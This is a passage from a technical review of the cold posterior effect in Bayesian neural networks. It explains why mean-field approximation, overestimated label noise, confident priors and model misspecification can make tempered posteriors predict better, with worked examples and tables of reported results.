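Suppose that a model has two weights with prior variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and there are nine observations. Every input has length 1 and lies on the line x₁ = x₂. The data then determine the sum of the weights quite well and say nothing about their difference. The table compares the exact posterior with the mean-field one, and adds the same example with 1,024 weights:

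| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, of 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| Prediction where the data lie, 2 weights | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Prediction at right angles to the data, 2 weights | 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| Prediction where the data lie, 1,024 weights | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Prediction at right angles to the data, 1,024 weights | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

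With two weights, the mean-field posterior is a circle, too narrow along the exact posterior's long axis and too wide along its short one. Predictions at the training inputs depend only on the short axis. With 1,024 weights, the information from the data is spread over so many axes that it barely constrains the approximation's predictions. Odgers and colleagues prove that the approximation's predictive variance converges to the prior's as the number of weights grows.

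Their main theorem extends this to any training inputs, provided that the prior has the same variance for every weight. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance exceeds the exact one by

(σ²α/N) × (total exact weight variance − total mean-field weight variance)

where σ² is the noise variance, α the prior precision and N the number of observations. The total mean-field weight variance is never larger than the exact one, so the excess is never negative. Overconfidence about the weights therefore turns into underconfidence about predictions. In the example with two weights, the formula gives (1.10 − 0.36)/9 = 0.08, the difference between 0.18 and 0.10.

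Cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by T and doesn't change the mean, so a suitable temperature corrects the predictions for typical inputs. Setting T too low does little harm. With 1,024 weights and inputs like the training data, predictions at T = 1 score about 0.073 nats worse than the exact posterior's, but at T = 0, with no weight uncertainty, they score only 0.002 nats worse. This could explain why variational methods seem to tolerate very cold settings.

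Odgers and colleagues checked the theory on real regression datasets, using a linear model with 500 fixed nonlinear features so they could compute the exact posterior. Over 15 random splits, the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones at a temperature below 1 on ordinary test data. That temperature was higher, and often above 1, on test points chosen to lie outside the training range.

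They ran one preliminary experiment on neural networks, fitting a sine curve with networks 16 and 512 units wide. The larger network had much wider uncertainty bands over the training data. This agrees with the theory, but they had no exact posterior to compare with, and nobody has shown that a similar theorem holds for neural networks.

### Wide networks can lose the mean as well

Mean-field inference gets at least the average prediction right in linear regression, but it may not in a neural network, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that the best mean-field approximation of a sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as the prior, regardless of the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, ask how much tempering it would take to undo this.

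They study networks with one hidden layer of M units and no nonlinearity, and let M grow while the data stay fixed. To make a prediction other than zero, the approximation must move some of its average weights away from zero, which the prior penalises. For a network whose average prediction has d coefficients w, the penalty is at least T√(dM) × |w|, while the gain in fit is at most a constant times |w|. Once M is large, the penalty outweighs the gain at T = 1 and all the average weights stay at zero. Tempering the likelihood can prevent this, but only if T falls at least as fast as 1/√M.

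The variance reacts later than the mean:

| How T falls as the width M grows | Average prediction | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly than 1/√M | zero, as under the prior | prior value |
| As 1/√M, with a small enough constant | between zero and the least-squares fit | prior value |
| Faster than 1/√M but more slowly than 1/M | least-squares fit | prior value |
| As 1/M | least-squares fit | between zero and the prior value |
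| Faster than 1/M | least-squares fit | zero |

The exact posterior has both a shrunken mean and a reduced variance. The second row can match its mean and the fourth its variance, but no schedule matches both. In a simulation with 40 observations, the exact posterior at the test input had mean 1.03 and variance 0.25. The schedule that matched the mean left the variance at the prior value of 0.5, and the schedule that matched the variance gave a mean of 2.05, about twice the exact value.

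The result suggests that errors of mean-field inference alone could require very low temperatures. For a layer of 1,000 units, 1/√M is about 0.03 and 1/M is 0.001, ignoring constants. The variational papers from 2018 to 2020 that Wenzel and colleagues listed used weights on the prior term from 1/2 down to 0.00001, so much of that range could reflect the approximation rather than a wrong model. But Zhang and Randrianarisoa tempered only the likelihood, and they leave cooling the whole posterior as an open question. Their networks are also linear, and the theorem describes the best possible approximation, which training may not find.

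### Seven methods side by side

Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) compared seven inference methods on three image datasets without data augmentation. They tested each method with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001.

Two of the methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, were mean-field. Bayes by Backprop is a standard algorithm from 2015, and IVON is a newer one that works much like an ordinary optimiser. A third method was the Laplace approximation. The other four were particle methods, which train a set of networks together and move each towards high posterior probability. To keep the networks different, two of these methods push their weights apart and two push their predictions apart.

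| Methods | Response to cooling | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (two) | pronounced improvement | weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | varied | good cross-entropy, poor calibration |
| Particles with separated weights (two) | little change | strong, often as good as SGD or better |
| Particles with separated predictions (two) | slight improvement | strong, often as good as SGD or better |

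The prior family mattered far less. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped, although the priors have very different tails. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors helped under SG-MCMC, but in their supplementary experiments with mean-field inference, the prior also made little difference. This makes sense because a Gaussian approximation has thin tails whatever the prior.

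The pattern across methods fits the theory for linear regression. The theory could also explain why the Laplace approximation responded to cooling at all, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the log posterior's curvature matrix. In linear regression, this gives exactly the mean-field variances.

Cheng and colleagues did many runs, but their comparison of priors is limited because they fixed each prior's settings throughout, and so compared shapes but not scales. They also tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size on validation accuracy, from a small set of options. Settings that give the best accuracy can give poor probabilities, which they blame for spikes in the Laplace approximation's cross-entropy and calibration error. Their accuracy results are therefore more reliable than their results on uncertainty.

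It is also unclear why the particle methods perform steadily. They may approximate the posterior well, and the posterior may need no cooling. But they use very few networks compared with the millions of weights in a ResNet-18, so the networks may sit near separate peaks of the posterior, as in a deep ensemble, which is already the limit of a cold posterior. Lowering the temperature would then change little, because the approximation never had the spread of the posterior at T = 1. Runs with HMC or SG-MCMC on the same networks could distinguish the two cases, but the study did not include them.

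## Is overestimated label noise the common cause?

Data augmentation, data curation and a vague prior could all produce the cold posterior effect by making the model assume noisier labels than the benchmarks contain. Augmentation weakens the evidence in each label, curation removes the ambiguous images, and a vague prior may leave a lot of probability on networks that make uncertain predictions on the training images. In each case the posterior at T = 1 fits the training labels too loosely, and cooling tightens the fit. Kapoor and colleagues make this argument in the *Appendix for On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), in reply to the view that the effect has several unrelated causes.

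### Noise in regression

The mechanism is clearest in regression, where a Gaussian likelihood has an explicit noise parameter. If f(x) is the model's value at x and σ² is the noise variance, the likelihood of an observation y is proportional to exp(−(y − f(x))²/2σ²). Raising it to the power 1/T gives exp(−(y − f(x))²/2Tσ²), which is a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance Tσ². Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that the tempered posterior is therefore the exact posterior of the same model with a different noise variance. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 0.1, tempering the likelihood at T = 0.1 gives exactly the posterior for the true variance.

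The earlier example with nine observations shows how much this matters for prediction. Suppose the prior on the mean still has variance 1, but the true noise variance is 0.1 instead of the assumed 1. The last column gives the average negative log-probability of a new observation, in nats, over many true means drawn from the prior:

| Treatment | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Noise variance added for a new observation | Average loss |
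|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed noise variance 1, T = 1 | 0.9ȳ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Likelihood tempered, T = 0.1 | 0.989ȳ | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Whole posterior cooled, T = 0.1 | 0.9ȳ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood tempered, T = 0.1, but noise for new observations left at 1 | 0.989ȳ | 0.011 | 1 | 0.98 |

Cooling the whole posterior comes close to the best possible loss but doesn't reach it. Assuming too much noise pulls the estimate too far towards zero, and cooling the prior along with the likelihood doesn't correct this.

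The last row shows that sharpening the posterior alone achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the excess uncertainty is about the new observation. The noise variance has to be corrected there too. By contrast, a classifier has no separate noise term, so its class probabilities have to express any doubt about the label. Sharpening the posterior over networks can therefore change both the fit and the predicted noise.

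### The effect under exact inference

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) produced a cold posterior effect with exact inference in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They drew a function from a Gaussian process and observed it at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then computed the posterior with the same Gaussian process under three assumed noise levels. With the correct level, T = 1 gave the best test log-likelihood. With an assumed standard deviation of 1, a temperature below 1 was best, and with 0.01, a temperature above 1 was best.

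Cooling the whole posterior to temperature T, including the noise in new observations, gives the same predictions as ordinary inference with the noise variance and the Gaussian process's kernel (its covariance function) both multiplied by T. In regression, inference at any temperature is therefore exact Bayesian inference under some prior. Tuning T on held-out data is like empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior's settings from data.

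The experiment shows that overestimated noise is enough to produce the effect, and that inaccurate inference is not necessary. It does not show that neural networks overestimate noise, because the model's noise variance was deliberately set a hundred times too large. It suggests why statisticians and deep learning researchers recommend opposite temperatures. A model that assumes too little noise, the usual worry with messy data, needs T above 1, while a model that assumes too much needs T below 1.

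For classification, Adlam and colleagues used infinitely wide networks. As the hidden layers of a random network widen, its outputs approach a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. They used the kernel for a network with two hidden layers, with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 10,000 for testing, apparently without augmentation. The posterior has no closed form under a softmax likelihood, so they sampled from it with elliptical slice sampling, an MCMC method for models with Gaussian priors that needs no step size. Temperatures below 1 improved accuracy and log-likelihood.

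This is one of the few reported cases of the effect in image classification without augmentation or SG-MCMC. But the sampler had to explore about 450,000 values (ten for each training image), and the paper reports no check that it converged. A network with two hidden layers is also very different from a ResNet, for which T = 1 was close to the best temperature without augmentation.

Adlam and colleagues also suggest measuring how much label noise a classifier assumes by the probability that a second label for an image would differ from its known label. Someone told that a handwritten digit is labeled 7 would be almost certain that another reader would also call it a 7. In a two-class example with a logit variance of 1,000, the probability of a different second label was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

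If the labels had no noise, this probability would have to be zero, and every function in the posterior would have to fit every training label. Bayesian neural networks with standard priors don't meet this condition, but ensembles of networks trained with SGD often do. Adlam and colleagues think this may be why these ensembles often estimate uncertainty better on datasets with reliable labels.

### Why a softmax classifier has no noise setting

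A softmax classifier has no noise parameter like σ², so a researcher would normally write down the same likelihood whether they knew that a fifth of the labels were wrong or that all were right. Kapoor and colleagues work out how much noise that likelihood implies by treating each image's class probabilities as unknown.

The analysis uses the Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over ways to divide probability among C classes. It has one concentration parameter α_c for each class, and its density is proportional to the product of f_c^(α_c − 1), where f_c is the probability of class c. If all the parameters are 1, every division is equally likely. Multiplying this flat distribution by the likelihood of one label, f_y, raises the parameter of the labelled class from 1 to 2. The average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is 2/(C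 + 1) for the labelled class. That is 18% with ten classes and 2% with a hundred, even for an image in the training set.

Tempering the likelihood raises the labelled class's parameter to 1 + 1/T instead of 2, as though the image had 1/T identical labels. With a hundred classes and T = 0.01, the labelled class's average probability rises from 2% to 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that, on a clean benchmark, a cold posterior represents our beliefs more accurately than the untempered one.

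The calculation only illustrates the problem, because it assumes that all divisions of probability among the classes are equally likely in advance and that each image is independent of the others. A real prior over weights implies some other distribution, which nobody knows well, and the network uses the same weights for similar images, so their labels reinforce each other. On CIFAR-10, the real posterior at T = 1 classifies over 85% of the test images correctly with a cross-entropy of about 0.5, so it must be far more confident than 18%.

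One way to add a noise setting is to divide the logits by a constant T inside the softmax, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Kapoor and colleagues tested this "smoothed softmax" on CIFAR-10, and it did not remove the cold posterior effect. To see why, suppose we start from a flat prior on a coin's probability of heads and then see one head. Tempering the likelihood at T = 0.01 gives an average probability of heads of 0.99. With the smoothed version, even a very small T only makes all values above 0.5 equally plausible, so the average never rises above 0.75. In a neural network, dividing the logits by T has the same effect as rescaling the prior on the last layer, which changes little.

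### The noisy Dirichlet model

Kapoor and colleagues' alternative lowers the concentration parameters of the other classes instead of raising that of the labelled class. They set every concentration parameter to a small number α and add 1 for the labelled class. The labelled class then has an average probability of (1 + α)/(1 + Cα), the same as under a tempered likelihood with T = α.

The resulting distribution splits into two factors:

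Dirichlet(α, …, α + 1, …, α) ∝ Dirichlet(α, …, α) × f_y

The factor f_y is the ordinary softmax likelihood. The other factor does not depend on the label, so Kapoor and colleagues treat it as part of the prior. On each training image, it favours networks that give nearly all the probability to a single class, whichever that is. The resulting prior depends on the training images, and it does not favour confident predictions on other inputs.

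The two methods give the labelled class the same average probability but treat doubtful labels differently. With ten classes, that average is 92% for both tempering at T = 0.01 and the noisy Dirichlet model at α = 0.01. The chance that the labelled class has a probability below one half is about 6% under the noisy Dirichlet model, which counts the label once, and practically zero under the tempered likelihood, which counts it a hundred times.

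The model was numerically unstable in practice, so Kapoor and colleagues used an approximation that Milios and colleagues designed in 2018 for Gaussian processes. It replaces the Dirichlet distribution with an independent Gaussian for each logit. With α = 0.000001, the logit of the labelled class should be near −0.35 (variance 0.69) and the other logits near −20.7 (variance 13.8). This turns classification into regression on the logits, with an explicit noise variance.

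They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SG-MCMC for 1,000 epochs and averaged three runs. With α = 0.000001, accuracy was roughly constant across temperatures and nearly optimal at T = 1, whereas the ordinary softmax needed T = 0.001. The appendix gives more detailed results, with the test loss here divided by the 10,000 test images:

| Model | Accuracy | Loss per test image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 85.8% | 0.53 |
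| Softmax, T = 0.001 | 93.3% | 0.35 |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.000001 | 92.8% | 0.81 |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.0001 | 92.8% | 0.56 |
| Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 91.5% | 0.36 |

The noisy Dirichlet model comes within half a point of the cold posterior's accuracy, but its loss is much higher. At α = 0.01, it nearly matches the cold posterior's loss but is almost two points less accurate. No setting matches the cold posterior on both measures. According to the published paper, the loss is averaged over the sampled networks, which penalises overconfidence more than the loss of their combined prediction would. Still, only the accuracy results support the claim that the model removes the cold posterior effect.

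There is less evidence from runs without augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues compared runs with and without augmentation only by their fit to the training images. Augmentation loosened that fit, and lowering α tightened it, as lowering the temperature does. They did not report how well the noisy Dirichlet model predicts test images without augmentation, where the ordinary posterior hardly needs cooling.

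### Adding real label noise

If cooling corrects for overestimated label noise, it should become unnecessary once the labels really are noisy. Kapoor and colleagues corrupted a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and repeated the experiment. The table shows test accuracy, with the best setting chosen on the test set:

| Corrupted labels | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, best temperature | Noisy Dirichlet, best α |
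|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 93.3% (T = 0.001) | 92.8% (α = 0.0001) |
| 10% | 83.1% | 89.7% (T = 0.1) | 90.3% (α = 0.001) |
| 20% | 80.6% | 88.5% (T = 0.1) | 88.7% (α = 0.01) |
| 50% | 68.7% | 81.9% (T = 0.1) | 82.6% (α = 0.01) |
| 80% | 41.2% | 59.9% (T = 0.1) | 60.6% (α = 0.01) |

The best temperature rises from 0.001 to 0.1 when a tenth of the labels are corrupted, as the theory predicts, but it stays at 0.1 as the labels become noisier. With 80% corrupted labels, cooling to T = 0.1 still adds almost 19 points, and temperatures above 1 make the results worse. Overly clean labels are unlikely to explain why cooling helps in this case. The posterior at T = 1 seems to give the data too little weight for some other reason, such as undercounted augmented copies or a prior that is too strong.

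Aitchison had found the opposite in 2020, when adding label noise to CIFAR-10 removed the benefit of cooling and then made cooling harmful. Both experiments used SG-MCMC, and it is unclear which difference in their settings explains the disagreement.

The noisy Dirichlet model is clearly better calibrated than softmax when labels are noisy. With 20% of labels corrupted, its expected calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.144 for the best cooled softmax and 0.179 for softmax at T = 1. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of the best cooled softmax. This is consistent with cooling counting each wrong label many times, which pushes the network to memorise it.

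### Moving the confidence into the prior

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) tried to get the benefits of cooling with an ordinary likelihood and a proper prior. They first ruled out the simplest solution, a wider Gaussian prior on the weights. They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, using 15 prior scales and 16 temperatures. Wider priors made networks drawn from the prior more confident, but every posterior at T = 1 had low confidence on the training images. Cooling could raise that confidence to 99% even when networks drawn from the prior gave nearly uniform predictions.

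They therefore put a prior directly on the predictions. If p_y is the probability of the correct class, a cold likelihood splits into

p_y^(1/T) = p_y^(1/T − 1) × p_y

The factor p_y on the right is the ordinary likelihood. The other factor can't be a prior, because it depends on the label. Marek and colleagues replace p_y in that factor with the largest class probability, max p, which doesn't depend on the label, and call the result, (max p)^(1/T − 1), a confidence prior. When the correct class has the highest probability, the confidence prior times the ordinary likelihood equals the cold likelihood.

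Here is the result for one image with two classes and T = 0.1:

| Probability of the correct class | Ordinary likelihood | Confidence prior | Product | Cold likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.039 | 0.0000000001 |

The confidence prior and the cold likelihood differ greatly when the network confidently predicts a class other than the label. If the label is wrong, the confidence prior lets the network stay confident in the true class with a small penalty, while the cold likelihood penalizes this so heavily that it almost rules it out. Marek and colleagues prove that both versions converge to complete certainty in the labelled class as T goes to zero, and show that the two have the same local shape around a network that classifies every training image correctly. They conclude that a cold posterior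 approximates a valid Bayesian posterior with an unusual prior.

The confidence prior is almost impossible to sample from, because gradient-based samplers can get stuck near its maximum at the wrong class (bottom row of the table). At a very low temperature, over 99.9999% of the probability lies near the correct class, yet up to half the samples could get stuck near the wrong one. The cold likelihood avoids this problem because its gradient always points towards the labelled class.

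The prior is also very strong. Its log-density is a sum over training images, so unlike an ordinary prior, it does not lose influence as the dataset grows. At T = 0.001, giving a single image a highest probability of 0.99 instead of 1 lowers a network's prior density by a factor of about 23,000. The repeated judgements that Peterson and colleagues collected show that people are not that certain about CIFAR-10, so clean benchmark labels may justify some cooling, but not cooling to T = 0.001.

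### The version they could sample

Marek and colleagues returned to the Dirichlet prior for their experiments. They show that its density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Increasing a single bias in the last layer indefinitely sends the density to infinity, so the prior is not a valid distribution over weights. This explains why Kapoor and colleagues' exact model was unstable.

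They also separately tested the two parts of the Gaussian approximation that Kapoor and colleagues used instead, a quadratic likelihood term and a prior. Neither the implied prior with an ordinary likelihood nor the quadratic likelihood alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The success of the noisy Dirichlet model therefore does not show that changing only the prior is enough.

Their solution, DirClip, is a Dirichlet prior that clips log-probabilities at a chosen minimum, such as −10 or −50. This bounds the density, so combining it with a Gaussian prior on the weights gives a valid distribution. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering α from 1 raised a ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the cold posterior's. These experiments used T = 1 and the ordinary softmax likelihood, so they are better evidence than the noisy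 Dirichlet results for the claim that a prior can replace cooling, at least for accuracy.

The method has several numerical problems:

- **Starting point.** From random initial weights, training works only when α is above 0.8. Below that, accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level. The prior pushes each prediction towards the nearest class, and with a small α this push can overpower the label. The threshold is (C − 2)/C for C classes, so it would be 0.98 with a hundred classes, leaving little room to adjust the prior. Marek and colleagues got around this by starting from a network that SGD had already trained to 100% training accuracy.
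- **Overconfidence.** Almost 90% of the predicted log-probabilities on the training set were below the clipping value, so the result depends on where one clips. On the test set, sampled networks gave the correct class a log-probability below −10 for almost 10% of the images. Samples from the cold posterior never did this.
- **Cost.** Because of these errors, the test log-likelihood got worse as the accuracy improved. With 200 sampled networks instead of the usual 8, it became similar to that of the cold posterior, which needed only about 20. The project used about 30 million epochs of training in total, which limited it to one architecture and one dataset.

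The Dirichlet prior also has a conceptual problem, because it favors tiny probabilities rather than confidence. With three classes and α = 0.01, a prediction split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing on the third, has a density hundreds of times higher than a prediction of 99% for one class. Both this prior and Kapoor and colleagues' version also use a density defined on predictions, unchanged, as a density on weights. This omits a correction for how changes in the weights affect the predictions, so the predictions of networks drawn from the prior do not follow the intended Dirichlet distribution. Marek and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the correction to future work. They say that cold posteriors remain the practical choice because they are much easier to sample.

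### Findings the label-noise account does not cover

Clean labels cannot be the main reason to cool the posterior, because a ResNet sampled with SG-MCMC on CIFAR-10 hardly needs cooling without augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the assumed noise can be about right without augmentation, but they did not measure it independently. Adlam and colleagues' test could measure it by comparing the model's probability that a second label would differ from the first with how often people disagree about labels. None of these papers made that comparison for a ResNet.

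Without such a measurement, the explanation is hard to refute. When Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect persisted with valid likelihoods for augmented data, Kapoor and colleagues correctly replied that a valid likelihood can still describe the labelling process badly. But if any remaining gain from cooling counts as a sign of misjudged noise, the explanation predicts little.

Label noise also does not explain why the effect grew on smaller random subsets of SVHN. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that, on very small datasets, the posterior stays too wide in directions that the data don't constrain, which is a problem with the prior. They also trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The training fit improved with more images, so they conclude that dataset size does not explain the poor fit with augmentation. But we would also expect a looser fit on small subsets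 if the prior were too strong.

The two-cluster experiment in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* is a more direct counterexample. Its likelihood was correct, and its decision boundary at T = 1 was too complicated. A model that assumes too much label noise should produce a boundary that is too simple.

Approximate inference is another exception, because the mean-field posteriors that Odgers and colleagues studied can need cooling even when the model uses the true noise variance.

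## Does a gain from cooling show that the model is wrong?

The explanations based on data augmentation, data curation and the prior share the idea that if cooling improves predictions, some part of the model is faulty. Wenzel and colleagues argued this in 2020, writing that gains below T = 1 point to a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the inference procedure. They relied on the theorem that Bayesian predictions score best on average when all three are right. But the theorem does not determine which temperature is best when one is wrong. Some faulty models predict best at a temperature above 1, and for others the temperature hardly matters.

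### Wrong models that need warming

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied linear regression with a model that assumed the same noise level at every input, when the real noise level varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted its weight to models with more and more variables instead of settling on a good one. They found that Bayesian inference can fail this way both when averaging over models of different sizes and in ridge regression, which puts a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, much like the usual prior on network weights.

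Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, which they call the learning rate and which equals 1/T. Their method, SafeBayes, learns this power from the data. When the standard posterior failed to concentrate, SafeBayes tended to choose small values, and so temperatures above 1.

A simpler example shows how one kind of error can call for either direction. Suppose we estimate a mean from n observations with a flat prior, assuming a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is s². We temper the posterior but keep the assumed noise for new observations. The predictive variance at temperature T is then 1 + T/n, while the average squared error of the prediction is s²(1 + 1/n). The expected score is best when the two match:

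T = (n + 1)s² − n

If this formula gives a negative number, the best temperature is 0.

| True noise variance | Best T, 9 observations | Gain over T = 1, in nats | Best T, 99 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.047 | 51 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.153 | 101 |

As in Adlam and colleagues' Gaussian process experiment, whether cooling or warming helps depends on whether the model assumes too much noise or too little. But the best temperature is a poor measure of how wrong the model is. With a true variance of 2, the best temperature is 11 for nine observations and 101 for 99 observations, although the model's error is the same in both cases. A best temperature of 0.001 for an image classifier therefore does not mean that its likelihood is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

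### Why a gain from cooling implies underfitting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, prove that a wrong model produces the effect only if its posterior underfits. They temper the likelihood alone and write λ for 1/T. As λ rises, the training loss, averaged over networks drawn from the posterior, changes at the rate

−Var(log p(D | θ))

where the variance is taken across the posterior. Since a variance is never negative, a sharper likelihood never increases the average training loss. The loss stays constant only if every network in the posterior fits the data equally well, which means that the data have not changed the prior at all.

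Cooling lowers the training loss whether or not it helps on test data. If it also lowers the test loss, some other distribution over networks predicts better than the Bayes posterior on both, which is how Zhang, Wu and colleagues define underfitting. The theorem rules out errors that make the posterior overfit, but it does not identify the error.

A second theorem gives the condition for T = 1 to be locally optimal. Suppose the Bayes posterior is updated on one new example from the real process, and the result is averaged over all the examples that process could produce. Slightly cooling the Bayes posterior improves predictions exactly when this averaged posterior fits the old training data better than the Bayes posterior does.

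Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to networks A and B. The log-likelihood of the training data is −10 under A and −12 under B. On a typical new example, A gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.4. Updating on that example raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.67, and the average log-likelihood of the training data rises from −11 to −10.67. Cooling to T = 0.8 also favours A, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.62 and the averaged probability of the correct label from 0.60 to 0.65. If B had predicted the new example better, A's closer fit to the training data would have been overfitting, and warming would have helped.

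If new examples followed the model's own averaged predictions, updating on them would, on average, leave the posterior unchanged, and T = 1 would be locally optimal. So cooling helps when real examples differ from those predictions in a way that favours networks with a lower training loss. Such differences occur on a single problem even when the model is correct, so a small gain is only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

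Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, using SGLD, ten sampled networks per posterior and three random seeds. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.0005 produced severe underfitting and a strong cold posterior effect. Raising the standard deviation to 1 made the effect much weaker. Doubling the logits inside the softmax, so that the model assumed less label noise, also weakened the effect.

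They also tested augmentation that carries no useful information, by rearranging the pixels of the training images in a fixed scrambled order. Cooling then worsened the average loss of the sampled networks, whereas it helped with ordinary augmentation. This control shows that augmentation does not create a need for cooling by itself. The narrow prior is less informative, because it shows that a bad prior can produce the effect, but nobody would choose a prior that narrow.

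Both theorems describe only the slope at T = 1, so they can miss a gain that appears only at much lower temperatures. They also cover only likelihood tempering, whereas cooling the whole posterior tightens the prior too, which can raise the training loss. Zhang, Wu and colleagues use this difference to explain why larger networks showed a weaker cold posterior effect in their experiments but a stronger one in Wenzel and colleagues' work. For the same reason, the theorems don't cover the two-cluster experiment of 2021, in which cooling the whole posterior gave a simpler decision boundary and the gain may have come from less overfitting.

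### Is a cold posterior the Bayes posterior of another model?

In 2020, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* defended tempering as a reasonable response to a misspecified model. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Wenzel and colleagues objected that a cold likelihood is not a valid distribution over classes. For example, if a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, tempering at T = 0.5 squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which sum to 0.52 instead of 1.

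Zeno and colleagues answered this for classification in 2021, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues extended the answer to other likelihoods. They split the cold likelihood into two factors:

p_y^λ = [p_y^λ / Σ_c p_c^λ] × Σ_c p_c^λ

The first factor is a valid likelihood because it sums to 1 over the classes. The second does not depend on the label, so it can move into the prior. The result is the ordinary Bayes posterior of a model with a sharper likelihood and a different prior. For two classes and T = 0.5, the factors are:

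| Probability of the labelled class | New likelihood | Factor moved into the prior | Product (cold likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

The new prior favours networks that make confident predictions on the training images, whether or not those predictions are right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also prove that the new likelihood becomes less noisy as T falls. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* instead keeps the ordinary likelihood and puts the whole correction into the prior.

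In Aitchison's model of data curation, an image is kept only if S labellers agree on its class. This gives the split a concrete meaning at T = 1/S. The factor moved into the prior is the probability that the labellers agree, and the new likelihood is the probability of the recorded class given that they agreed. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the missing 0.48 is the probability that two labellers disagree and the image is discarded. So the cold likelihood is a sensible model of at least one labelling process.

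However, the argument has several weaknesses as a general defence of cold posteriors. The new prior depends on the training images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule permits this, because a classifier models only the labels and takes the images as given. But the prior gets stronger with every image. With 100 images at T = 0.5, its extra factor is more than 10^19 times as large for a network that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 on every image as for one that gives it 0.6. Few people's prior beliefs would favour the first network so strongly.

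The equivalence also applies only to the distribution over weights, not to the predictions. Using the new model consistently would mean predicting with its sharper likelihood too, so a network that gives a class probability 0.6 would contribute 0.69 to the average. In the standard experiments it still contributes 0.6. In the earlier regression example with overestimated noise, tempering gained almost nothing without the same correction to the noise assumed for new observations.

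Wenzel and colleagues had already conceded, when discussing augmentation, that a suitable reweighting of the prior can produce any posterior. Rewriting a cold posterior as a Bayes posterior therefore does not show that the new model is sensible. If we accept the new model, a gain from cooling means that the new model describes the data better than the original one did, which supports the original inference. Choosing the temperature then becomes part of choosing a model and no longer breaks Bayes' rule.

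*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) applies this view by treating the temperature as a model parameter and estimating it from the data, which avoids sampling a new posterior for every temperature on a grid. It also stresses that a colder temperature is not always better.

### A guarantee that needs a temperature

Pitas and Arbel argue that a gain from cooling needs no faulty model, because Bayesian inference does not guarantee good predictions on new data with high probability. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from learning theory, do give such guarantees. In one version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every distribution ρ over networks satisfies

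average test loss ≤ average training loss + [KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) + M(λ)] / (λn)

Here π is the prior, n is the number of training examples, and KL(ρ, π) measures how far ρ is from the prior. M(λ) measures how badly the training loss can underestimate the test loss for networks drawn from the prior. For a fixed λ, the tempered posterior with T = 1/λ minimises the right-hand side, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayes posterior. But as λ increases, M grows and dividing by λn shrinks the other terms, so the guarantee can be tightest at any temperature.

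A second bound, due to Catoni, applies to the error rate of a classifier. Suppose we have 10,000 examples and hold ρ fixed. With a training error of 5% and 100 nats for the KL and δ terms together, the bound on the test error is smallest at T ≈ 1.7, where it is 8.7%, compared with 9.2% at T = 1. With a training error of 1% and 1,000 nats, it is smallest at T ≈ 0.4, where it is 12.8%, compared with 16.5% at T = 1. So the argument explains why T = 1 is not special, but it does not by itself predict a cold posterior.

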